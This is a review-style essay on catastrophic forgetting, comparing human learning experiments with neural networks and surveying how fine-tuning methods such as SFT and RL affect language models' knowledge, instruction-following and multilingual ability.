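where *σ* is a standard deviation. With standard deviations of 10 for the overall level and 5 for the leaning, the correlation is (100 − 25) / (100 + 25) = 0.6. Yet anyone who gains five points on *A* by changing only their leaning loses five on *B*. The correlation is positive because people differ more in their overall level than in how they divide it, and the same caution applies to benchmark scores that correlate across language models.

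Observers can just as easily infer a trade-off where none exists. If a college admits only applicants whose mathematics and verbal scores add up to about the same total, the two scores will be negatively correlated among its students, because those with weaker mathematics needed better verbal scores to get in. This would happen even if studying mathematics did no harm to verbal ability.

Overall levels of ability can also change. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies covering more than 600,000 people, which used methods such as comparing cohorts before and after a country raised its school-leaving age. They estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Schooling evidently does more than redistribute a fixed total among abilities, although IQ is an average and could rise while one of its component abilities declined.

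## Experiments that give people and neural networks the same tasks

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add 1 to other numbers, then to add 2. By the end it could no longer do any of the original sums. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits this experiment and a similar one by Roger Ratcliff with drawing attention to this kind of forgetting. People who learn two things in a row usually remember much more of the first, and researchers have since given people and networks the same tasks to find out why.

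### How a network forgot its sums

McCloskey and Cohen's network first practised 17 sums containing a 1, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it got them all right. It then practised 17 sums containing a 2. Its score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds, 1% after ten, and zero by the fifteenth. The network stored all the sums in the same weights, so every correction for a new sum also changed its answers to the old ones.

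McCloskey and Cohen compared a neural network with the volunteers in an experiment by Barnes and Underwood (1959). The volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned a new adjective for each syllable. They forgot the old adjectives gradually, whereas the network, trained on a similar task, lost them abruptly.

This comparison was a little unfair to the network, because the volunteers had been learning words since childhood and the network started untrained. McRae and Hetherington (1993) found that catastrophic forgetting disappeared if they first trained a network on a random sample of material from the same field, provided the field had plenty of regular structure. Some of the forgetting was also shallow. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) found that networks often relearned "lost" material very quickly, as did the language models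 that Zheng and colleagues retrained, although later work found deeper losses too.

Animals can also forget abruptly. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They took as long to make the second switch as the first, as if they had never learned the original delay. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch back quickly. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) found signs of catastrophic interference between movements that people had learned, but only under some conditions.

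### One task at a time, or both together

In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (2018), Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues had about 200 adults plant trees in two imaginary gardens. People had to learn by trial and error that how well a tree grew depended on its leaves in one garden and its branches in the other. Everyone had 400 practice trials. One group spent 200 in the first garden and then 200 in the second, while others switched every 20 trials, every two trials or at random. The test used new trees, switched gardens at random and gave no feedback.

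The people who had switched only once did best, beating the random group by about half a standard deviation. The random group was more likely to use one compromise rule for both gardens. A deep network, by contrast, quickly mastered both gardens when the trials were mixed, but with long blocks its performance on the old garden fell to chance after each switch.

Prior knowledge seems to explain part of the difference. People who already tended to sort the trees by leaves and branches benefited most from training in blocks. When Flesch and colleagues let a network learn what the trees looked like before teaching it about the gardens, its forgetting decreased but did not stop.

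Experiments with stories found a similar contrast between people and networks. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, people read 200 short stories and predicted what would happen next, which depended on the story's setting. *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts* reports that people learned the patterns quickly when stories with the same setting came in long blocks and struggled when the settings alternated, while a standard recurrent network (one that processes events in sequence) failed with blocks.

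But training in blocks can harm people's performance too. Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, asked 200 people to press one key for yellow dots moving up or blue dots moving down, and another key for the other two combinations of color and direction. One group of 50 saw mostly one half of the combinations early in training, such as the yellow ones, and mostly the other half later. By the end of training, 63% of this group scored above 65%, but only 16% did so on a test with all the combinations. In a group that saw all the combinations throughout, with the same mix of difficulty levels, the figures were 46% and 40%.

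The networks had the same problem more severely. Nearly all of those trained in blocks passed the 65% mark in training, but none passed it in the test. Blocks probably helped in the gardens because each garden had its own complete rule. With the dots, each block contained only half of a rule, and people could do well in a block without learning the whole rule.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, offer another explanation for the human advantage with blocks. A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Russin and colleagues think people do something similar when they work out a simple rule and hold it in mind. Their network, which could learn both in context and by changing its weights, did better with blocks when a task had a simple rule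 and better with mixed examples when it didn't, as people do.

In another task, an animal's colour and species determined its position on a grid. In an earlier experiment, 47 of 58 people who saw related examples together could place new combinations, compared with 36 of 60 who saw them shuffled. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, learning from nine examples in a prompt, also did better when related examples came together. So the contrast between people and networks depends partly on how the network learns. Learning from a prompt can't overwrite old knowledge, because the weights stay the same.

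Learning from examples in view can, however, leave less in memory afterwards. When Russin and colleagues randomly blocked the network's access to earlier examples, it learned more slowly and made more mistakes. Those mistakes caused larger changes to the weights, and the network later remembered more without the examples in view. Human experiments have found a similar trade-off between learning quickly and remembering for longer. The trade-off may be avoidable, though. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, two groups of 50 people had the same training in different orders. One group became better at using examples in view and was no worse at recalling stored answers.

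### Do people who transfer more also forget more?

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, gave 305 people and a matching network for each the same trials in the same order. They had to learn where six imaginary plants grew on a circular planet in summer and winter. A plant's winter position was always a fixed angle from its summer position, such as 120° clockwise. After 120 trials, six new plants appeared, with no announcement that the task had changed. The angle stayed the same for 103 people, shifted by 30° for 101, and shifted by 180° for the other 101. Everyone then returned to the original plants.

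During this last phase, people received feedback on summer positions only, so they couldn't relearn the winter rule. Holton and colleagues measured interference by how often people applied the second rule to the original plants. If *x* is the angle between someone's winter answer and the correct summer position, their model is

$$p(x) = \pi\,f(x;\theta_B,\kappa) + (1-\pi)\,f(x;\theta_A,\kappa)$$

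where *θ_A* and *θ_B* are the two rules, *f* is a bell-shaped curve wrapped around a circle, and *κ* measures how closely the answers cluster around a rule. The interference score is *π*, which runs from 0 for someone who uses only the old rule to 1 for someone who uses only the new one.

Both people and networks started the second task better when its rule was similar to the first, but the similar rule also interfered more with what they had learned before. When networks returned to the plants from the first task, those that had learned the 30° shift applied the new rule, while those that had learned the 180° shift went back to the correct one. The difference was smaller in people, whose average interference score was about 0.2 higher after the 30° shift than after the 180° shift.

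The networks' internal activity suggests why. A network learning a similar rule reused and altered its existing pattern of activity. When the new rule was the opposite of the old one, the network formed a separate pattern, which took longer but left the old one intact.

When people who had learned the 30° shift returned to the original plants, 38 mostly used the new rule ("lumpers") and 42 mostly used the old one ("splitters"). Holton and colleagues reproduced much of this difference in networks by changing the size of the starting weights. Small weights led to "rich" learning, in which the two tasks shared a pattern of activity, and large weights led to "lazy" learning, in which the tasks stayed mostly separate. The table converts the accuracy scores into average errors in degrees.

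| Measure | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra error on first meeting the new plants | 38° | 11° | 77° | 31° |
| Error on a plant whose winter position they had to infer | 56° | 34° | 74° | 11° |
| Error on summer positions, which they had to memorise | 59° | 72° | 56° | 64° |

The people who transferred more, the lumpers, also suffered more interference. Greater effort alone doesn't explain their better transfer, because they were worse than the splitters at memorising individual positions. They were also worse at recalling which half of the experiment a plant had first appeared in (76% correct, compared with 90%).

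It is unclear whether the lumpers had lost the old rule. Nobody had told them that there were two tasks, and they received no feedback on winter positions when the old plants returned. Someone who thought the planet's rule had changed for good would have kept using the new one, even while remembering the old one. A few trials with feedback could have helped to distinguish forgetting from a changed default, since a person who still knew the old rule should return to it almost at once.

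Similar tasks don't always help each other, even at the start of learning. Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, had 54 people learn two tasks in alternation while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic fields. In one task, the amounts of water and light determined whether a seed would grow, and in the other, the seed's position on a map did. People whose two tasks had the same structure got 60% right during training, compared with 67% for people whose tasks had different structures.

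People saw both kinds of information on the screen at once and had to ignore one, which may be harder when the tasks are alike. The gap shrank with practice and was no longer significant in the final test. Meanwhile, brain activity for the two similar tasks became more distinct. Menghi and colleagues found that neural networks also needed more training to separate similar tasks.

### How brains are thought to limit forgetting

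In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by having two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus quickly records new events. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. If the neocortex learned every new event that quickly, it would overwrite old knowledge, as the addition network did. The hippocampus replays new events over time so that the neocortex can fit them in among older ones.

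Some of this replay happens during sleep. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) found that hippocampal cells that had been active together while rats explored tended to be active together again when the rats slept. Girardeau and colleagues (2009) interrupted the bursts of activity that accompany replay, and their rats learned a maze more slowly. This is good evidence that the bursts help store new memories, but weaker evidence that they protect old ones, which the experiment didn't test.

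Brains may also reduce interference through sparse coding, in which only a few neurons respond to any one thing. If two memories each use *k* neurons chosen at random from *n*, they share on average

$$\frac{k^2}{n}$$

neurons. With 1,000 neurons, two memories that use 500 each will share about 250. If they use 20 each, they will usually share none. French reduced forgetting in networks by making their activity sparser, but notes that sparse networks can be worse at generalising to new examples. This is much the same compromise that separates lumpers from splitters.

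The brain can also protect individual synapses. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses strengthen, and the tiny neuronal spines that hold them grow. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments in which these enlarged spines survived while the mice learned other things, and the mice still had the skill months later. When researchers selectively erased the spines, the mice lost the skill.

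### Copying the brain's protection of synapses

Kirkpatrick and colleagues built a similar form of protection into networks and called it elastic weight consolidation. After a network has learned task A, the method estimates how much each weight matters to that task. While the network learns task B, the method makes the important weights harder to move, as if a stiffer spring held each of them in place. Training minimises

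$$L_{\text{total}} = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

Here *L_B* is the loss on task B alone, and the rest is a penalty for changing weights that task A depends on. *w_i* is the current value of weight *i*, and *a_i* is its value at the end of training on task A. *F_i*, an entry in the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sharply A's loss would rise if that weight moved. The researcher chooses *λ* to set how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

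Suppose *λ* is 2 and two weights each move by 0.5. A weight with an *F* of 10 adds 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 to the loss, while one with an *F* of 0.1 adds only 0.025. Training on task B will therefore mostly change the second weight. Large networks usually have many sets of weights that solve a task, so training has a good chance of finding one close to the old solution.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on a series of handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each of which shuffled the pixels in a different way. With ordinary training, the network lost accuracy on the earlier tasks. Protecting every weight equally preserved more of that accuracy but left the network too little freedom to learn new tasks. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned the new tasks and retained the old ones, with only a modest rise in errors as the tasks accumulated.

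They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, where playing all ten at human level or better earned the maximum total score of 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, while agents trained with the penalty learned several games. These agents also had other help, including a few weights reserved for each game and a short-term store of recent play.

A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that elastic weight consolidation greatly reduces forgetting but found that it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient. It is uncertain whether people rely on anything like it over short periods. Holton and colleagues simulated networks with elastic weight consolidation, with replay and with separate modules, and none behaved like the splitters, who seemed to avoid interference by memorising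 individual plants. The experiment took about 35 minutes, which left no time for sleep and may have been too short for synapses to stabilise.

### Where the comparison breaks down

People and neural networks can behave similarly through different mechanisms. Holton and colleagues used two-layer networks and no brain recordings, and point out that nothing in the brain directly corresponds to the starting weights that made their networks rich or lazy. Strittmatter and colleagues used networks with only four hidden units, and note that an earlier study of a deep network found no significant benefit from gradually increasing difficulty. Results from such small systems may not carry over to a language model with billions of weights.

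A brain also keeps changing when nobody is training it. It grows during childhood, continues to form and lose connections in adulthood, and strengthens some memories during sleep. The same person may therefore do better or worse a day later without any practice. A model's weights stay the same between training sessions, so developers can ask it thousands of questions without changing it, whereas a person learns from the test and gets tired.

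Nobody can copy or reset a brain, so comparing two training orders requires two groups of people, who will differ in other ways. Strittmatter and colleagues tested 50 people on each order but could simulate 10,000 networks. A developer can also train a model on its old data again if the new training goes badly.

Developers can use a saved copy of a model's original weights to repair it after fine-tuning. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuned two small language models on seven tasks each and checked them on nine other tests. Of the 126 results, 30 were worse by at least three percentage points and 55 were better by at least as much. The researchers then subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, broke the difference into components and kept only the largest. On average, this recovered 81% of the performance lost on the tests that had worsened, while the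 models kept 97% of their accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks. The method needs an exact record of every weight before fine-tuning, which nobody can obtain for the synapses of a living brain.

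## Fine-tuning experiments: how much is lost, and which abilities

If fine-tuning makes a model forget one American president and learn another, its score on a history test stays the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that these changes shouldn't cancel out, because knowing one president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare a model's answers to each question before and after fine-tuning.

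### Counting losses one question at a time

Harmon and colleagues count a question as forgotten if the model got it right before training and wrong afterwards. They call the opposite change backward transfer. If 15 questions out of 100 go from right to wrong and 5 go from wrong to right, the score falls by 10 points, but 15 questions count as forgotten.

On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. A model may guess right the first time and wrong the second without having forgotten anything. To correct for this, the team assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. Wrong guesses then outnumber lucky ones by *k* − 1 to one, so the wrong answers reveal roughly how many of the right ones were lucky. If accuracy is *a* before training and *b* afterwards, the amount to subtract from the raw forgetting is

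$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b)$$

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no question changes from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is then 10 points. The 20% error rate before training implies that about 6.7% of all answers were lucky guesses. Multiplying this by the 30% error rate after training gives a correction of 2 points, which leaves 8 points of forgetting. Harmon and colleagues use the same example but give a corrected figure of about 6 points, which doesn't match their formula.

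The formula probably subtracts too little. It assumes that a model will miss only 30% of the questions it once guessed right, the same rate as for any other question. But if the model is still guessing, it will miss three-quarters of them. In that case, luck could account for 5 of the 10 points.

By the same reasoning, a model that scores 80% on four-option questions knows about 73% of the answers, while one that scores 30% knows only about 7%. A weak model can look resistant to forgetting because it has little knowledge to lose.

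### What ordinary training costs

Harmon and colleagues applied these measures to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks.

| Training | Forgetting | Gains on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Low |
| Teaching a base model to follow instructions | Low to moderate, worst in culture and knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
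| Teaching a base model to reason step by step | Mostly low, but moderate in knowledge and large in culture | Large in mathematics and logic |
| Teaching an assistant to reason, with little data | Low | Low |
| Teaching an assistant to reason, with a lot of data | Varied | Varied |

Some of the gains probably come from abilities the base models already had. A base model often needs a carefully written prompt before it will answer a question, so training it to respond to plain requests also raises its scores on knowledge and mathematics tests.

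Some of the losses are equally superficial. When the team asked a coding model who was president of the US, it might answer and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract. Other models replied with a number when the test asked for the letter of an option. The scoring program can count such a reply as wrong even if the model can still answer the question correctly.

These losses are smaller than earlier experiments had led researchers to expect. According to Harmon and colleagues, Luo and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 10%, and that larger models forgot more. Such experiments typically train a model on one narrow task after another. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* points out that Luo and colleagues also used a fixed training recipe. Developers of general assistants usually mix many kinds of data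 instead, which works a little like replay, and they can discard a version that does badly on general tests.

Harmon and colleagues mostly found less forgetting in larger models, the opposite of the 2023 result. Small models that start near chance can't score much lower, which may explain part of the disagreement.

In Tang and colleagues' comparison, 19 models fine-tuned for mathematics, coding or nutrition lost an average of 33.2 percentage points on tests of general abilities. One 14-billion-parameter coding model from the Nemotron family lost 73.4 points on CoQA, which tests answering questions in conversation about a passage. Harmon and colleagues also found some of their heaviest forgetting in models trained on large amounts of code, and saw Nemotron coding models put their answers inside Python programs. The two teams' findings agree on narrow training on code, and their overall figures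 differ largely because Tang and colleagues tested mostly specialised models.

### Abilities, habits and reliability

Most of what Thede and colleagues found with CapTrack, their March 2026 test suite, would not show up on a knowledge test. They took seven models that were already working assistants, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and fine-tuned them on legal or medical material. The models had 4 billion to 80 billion parameters. The team used 60,000 examples for SFT, half of them from the specialist field, and 126,000 comparisons between answers for preference training.

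Across the legal models, multilingual performance fell the most. It dropped by about 9% after preference training and by as much as 29.4% after SFT in the Llama family, though Gemma models largely kept their multilingual ability. In the legal Qwen model, it fell by 16.4% while knowledge scores held steady. Thede and colleagues class this decline as a loss of ability, not a change in default behaviour or reliability.

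After legal supervised fine-tuning, knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3% in Llama models and 11.3% in Gemma models, mainly because of losses in mathematics and programming, while Qwen models stayed stable. The ability to understand a supplied text and stick to its facts hardly changed in any family.

Some of the largest changes were in default behaviour. These are the average changes after legal SFT:

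| What changed | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Share of the relevant information included in answers | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullet points, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

The bottom two rows describe habits, and many users would welcome shorter answers with fewer emojis. Thede and colleagues still count changes in these habits as forgetting, which they define as any harmful drift from the original model, though they acknowledge that some changes may suit a particular use. Their average of 12.7% forgetting after SFT therefore overstates the loss of ability. Preference training caused less than 3% forgetting.

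Other changes are harder to excuse. Gemma models became 54.9% less likely to attempt incomplete requests and usually refused them instead. Llama models became 16.6% worse at keeping track of earlier commitments in a conversation. Adding preference training after SFT reduced the Llama models' loss in following instructions from 13.5% to 1.7%, and they included more relevant information than the original models had. Such a large recovery suggests that much of the ability had survived, although a second round of training on different data can also teach a skill again.

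Larger models did better on some measures, such as citing the right source, but model size did not consistently predict how much a model would forget across abilities. Thede and colleagues used the same training settings for every model, which makes the model families easy to compare, but those settings may have suited some families better than others.

### Does mathematical training help or harm other skills?

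Mathematics is a popular subject for fine-tuning because a computer can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of more than 20 models trained for reasoning, many of which had improved at mathematics but not elsewhere. It also reports a controlled experiment in which one copy of the base model Qwen3-14B was trained by SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions, and another by RL with a reward for correct answers to the same problems. Each figure below is the average of four tests.

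| Type of test | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, medicine, coding, planning) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper gives the RL model's average for other reasoning as 60.0, but the model's four scores average 51.0. By either figure, mathematical training improved other kinds of reasoning. Only SFT damaged simpler skills, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation.

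Some of the individual scores behind the averages are odd. On HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of spotting made-up information, the SFT model scored 2.3%. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so the model must have been failing to answer in the required form. The base model scored only 35.7%, which suggests it had the same problem to a lesser degree.

A planning test caused similar trouble in the other direction. Huan and colleagues summarise each model with a "transferability index",

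$$TI = \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100$$

A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, scored +741.5 on this index for other reasoning, even though it did worse than the base model on two of the four tests. Nearly all of the gain came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% for the base model to 69.3%, a relative gain of 548%. The index divides by the improvement in mathematics, so this model's small improvement there inflated the index further.

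Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that Huan and colleagues had stopped SFT too early. They trained the same base model for one pass over about 20,000 worked mathematics problems and saw the same pattern of large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. When they kept going for eight passes, scores on coding, science and following instructions typically dipped, recovered and finished above those of the base model. The dip coincided with very long answers in which the model kept exploring unproductive approaches. Scores improved as the answers got shorter again.

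With other training material, the same model could end up much better or much worse outside mathematics:

| Training material | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Correct solutions with long reasoning | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Lower-quality solutions | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
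| Long reasoning about a simple number game | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on the number game improved the model's programming and science, though the game contains neither. Ren and colleagues think the model picked up general procedures, such as checking its work and backing out of dead ends. But the same training made it slightly worse at following instructions. Training on the lower-quality solutions made the model worse even at mathematics, so there was no trade-off.

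A model's scores don't always recover after eight passes through the training data. An InternLM model trained on the same long reasoning improved at mathematics, coding and science, but its score for following instructions fell from 51.1% to 46.9%. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen with double the number of passes and double the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, without letting the rate fall during training. Qwen's scores dropped on most tests, including mathematics. Training on the long reasoning also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

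### Does reasoning make models disobedient?

A model that can solve an olympiad problem may still fail to answer in lowercase when asked. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics problems that came with one to three extra instructions, such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas. The best model followed all the instructions on only 50.7% of the problems.

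To test whether training was responsible, Fu and colleagues taught base models to reason. Qwen2.5-7B originally obeyed every instruction on 67 of the 420 problems. That fell to 33 after SFT and 44 after RL without SFT, while its average mathematics score rose from 13.6% to 23.1% with SFT and 28.4% with RL. The halving after SFT is too large to be luck. But some of the other declines they report are tiny. For the smallest model, RL reduced the number of successes from 42 to 40.

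The base models were also poor at following instructions to begin with, as base models usually are, so their results don't show how much a good assistant would lose from the same training. Tang and colleagues started with models that followed instructions well, so their results do show this loss. Their mathematics models fell from 71.3% to 52.7% on IFEval.

Much of the problem seems to come from the reasoning itself. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that writing out its reasoning before answering could make a model worse at following instructions. The model's weights are the same whether or not it reasons first, so forgetting can't explain this drop.

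Fu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning pushes the instruction too far from the final answer. They tested this by repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then obeyed every instruction on 59.3% of the problems, up from 43.8%, so it could follow many instructions it had been ignoring. But it solved fewer problems correctly, 63.8% instead of 70.0%. The team calls this a trade-off between intelligence and obedience, but the reminder also interrupted the model's work and made it continue, which could have caused mistakes regardless of the reminder's content.

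Shorter reasoning has a similar effect. When RL limited a small model's responses to about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it followed every instruction on 19.0% of the problems and scored 28.7% in mathematics. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it followed every instruction on 14.3% of the problems and scored 39.8% in mathematics. The difference in instruction-following is only 20 problems out of 420, which is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the other results.

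### When translation training harms other languages

Translation offers a cleaner test because researchers can choose exactly which languages to train a model on. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) trained models to translate between English and a few other languages, then tested them on language pairs not included in that training.

Models forgot much more when trained on more data. With 117,000 pairs of sentences, most models forgot very little. With 54 million pairs, small models built only for translation almost completely lost the ability to translate into languages missing from the training data. The two datasets covered different languages and differed in quality, so Liu and Niehues also took samples of different sizes from the larger one. Forgetting was slight with 12,000 sentences per language pair, noticeable with 120,000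 and severe with 1.2 million. At each amount of data, larger models forgot less.

In one exception, a model lost the use of a skill even though it still had most of the abilities that skill requires. Liu and Niehues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to translate German and Czech into English and back, but never German into Czech. When they asked it to translate between two non-English languages from the training set, it replied in the right language 85.1% of the time before fine-tuning and only 22.1% afterwards. They think the model had learned to translate German into English regardless of the instruction.

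Liu and Niehues then trained another copy on the same sentences, but wrote each instruction in the target language. This version used the right language 82.0% of the time, and its translations between non-English languages were better than the original model's. It did just as well as the first version on the language pairs it was trained on. Improving translation into and out of English therefore did not require the earlier loss.

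Translation sometimes also improved for languages outside the training data. Both versions of Llama, for example, got better at translating from English into Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) reports that a modified form of SFT on mathematics barely changed a model's average on four general multiple-choice benchmarks, from 56.1% to 55.9%. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found that scores on such tests stay fairly stable even when fine-tuning does serious damage, and that most of the losses appear when a model has to write its own answer, as in coding, mathematics or following instructions.

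Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write FORM, a programming language for particle physics that barely appears in most language models' training data. Training on 4,633 examples raised the model's score on exact calculations from zero to 97.7%. The model lost 2.6 points on MMLU, 1.5 on school mathematics and 0.6 on Python programming. The last two losses come to three questions out of 200 and one out of 164, so they could easily be due to chance. The results are encouraging, but the experiment didn't test other languages or following general instructions, where other researchers found the biggest losses.

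How a test is scored can affect the results as much as which questions it contains. Huan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both tested the Qwen3-14B base model, before any fine-tuning, on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. One team got 60.4% and the other 77.8%. Because the starting scores differ by 17 points, it is risky to compare the size of the losses between the two papers. Papers also report losses in different units. Thede and colleagues report relative changes, while Tang and colleagues report percentage points. A relative fall of 16.4% from a score of 80%, for example, is a drop of about 13 points.

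Studies also differ in whether they start from a base model or an assistant. Almost any fine-tuning on questions and answers may improve how a base model responds, whereas an assistant has already learned to respond well and can lose that skill. This is probably one reason Harmon and colleagues found large gains when reasoning training began from a base model and no consistent pattern when it began from an assistant.

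Finally, researchers choose different training settings. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared two learning rates for ordinary SFT on mathematics. The model scored 22.1% on a 2024 competition with the higher rate and 21.3% with the lower one. But its score for following instructions fell from 73.9% to 54.4% with the higher rate, and only to 68.9% with the lower one. Choosing the rate by mathematics scores alone would have gained less than one point in mathematics and lost an extra 14.5 points on instructions.

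*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found a similar trade-off in chemistry. SFT raised a model's chemistry score by 34.6 points and lowered its score on earlier abilities by 1.4. Gaining another 2.2 points in chemistry lowered the score on earlier abilities by a further 7.1. Questions from the American bar exam were harder to learn without losses. The settings with the best overall balance gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. When the researchers limited the loss to three points, the best gain they found with SFT was 7.3.

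## Experiments on what causes forgetting and what prevents it

Two copies of a model can learn a new task equally well and still differ greatly in how much they forget, so learning the task can't explain all of the forgetting. The main suspected causes are drift away from the original model, training on answers the model didn't produce itself, and too little spare capacity in the weights.

### Drift away from the original model

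Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, some with SFT and others with RL, across many different settings. When the copies were equally good at the new task, the RL copies kept nearly all of their performance on six unrelated tests, while the SFT copies lost a lot, especially after mathematics. The team found the same pattern in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was tested on opening and closing drawers.

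The team explains this gap by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here *p(y)* is the original model's probability of giving answer *y*, and *q(y)* is the fine-tuned model's. Suppose the original model, asked to suggest a pet, says "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, and the fine-tuned model says "cat" 90% of the time. The divergence is

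$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

If "cat" had risen only to 60%, the result would be 0.02, and at 99% it would be 1.61. The measure grows quickly when the new model becomes much less likely to give an answer that the old one often gave.

Testing this idea takes far more training runs than is practical with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues also used a tiny network that recognised handwritten digits and items of clothing. They fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, so any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of a 4. Many different solutions were therefore perfectly accurate, and some were much closer than others to what the network already did.

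Across roughly 500 runs per training method, the KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34%, or 58% after scaling each change by its importance to the old task, as elastic weight consolidation does. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

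Drift could still be a symptom of something else that RL does differently. To check, the team calculated the perfect solution closest to the original network. If the network had given 0 a probability of 40%, 4 a probability of 20%, and the odd digits the rest, the closest perfect solution would give 0 two-thirds of the time and 4 one-third. SFT on answers drawn from this solution caused even less forgetting than RL. Only the example answers had changed, so RL's advantage can't come from anything unique to RL.

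In the digit network, gradient steps that produced more drift (KL divergence) on the digits also tended to point more directly towards a higher loss on clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why. They ran their most decisive test only on this small network, because nobody can work out the closest perfect solution for a language model that writes whole paragraphs.

### Training on the model's own answers

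Unlike SFT, RL trains a model on its own answers, which researchers call on-policy training. Each update therefore uses answers the model was already fairly likely to produce.

RL differs from SFT both in training on the model's own answers and in penalising wrong ones. To test how each difference affects forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two methods trained on answers the model generated during training, and two trained on a fixed set of answers. In each pair, only one method penalised wrong answers. Training on the model's own answers greatly reduced forgetting, while penalising wrong answers made little difference.

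Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and tested it on the others, as well as on mathematics and safety. These are the results for the largest Llama model, in percentage points:

| Training task | Gain with SFT | Loss elsewhere with SFT | Gain with RL | Loss elsewhere with RL |
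|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but this penalty doesn't seem to explain most of the results in the last column. When Chen and colleagues removed it, forgetting stayed about the same, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm learned less and still forgot little on most tasks.

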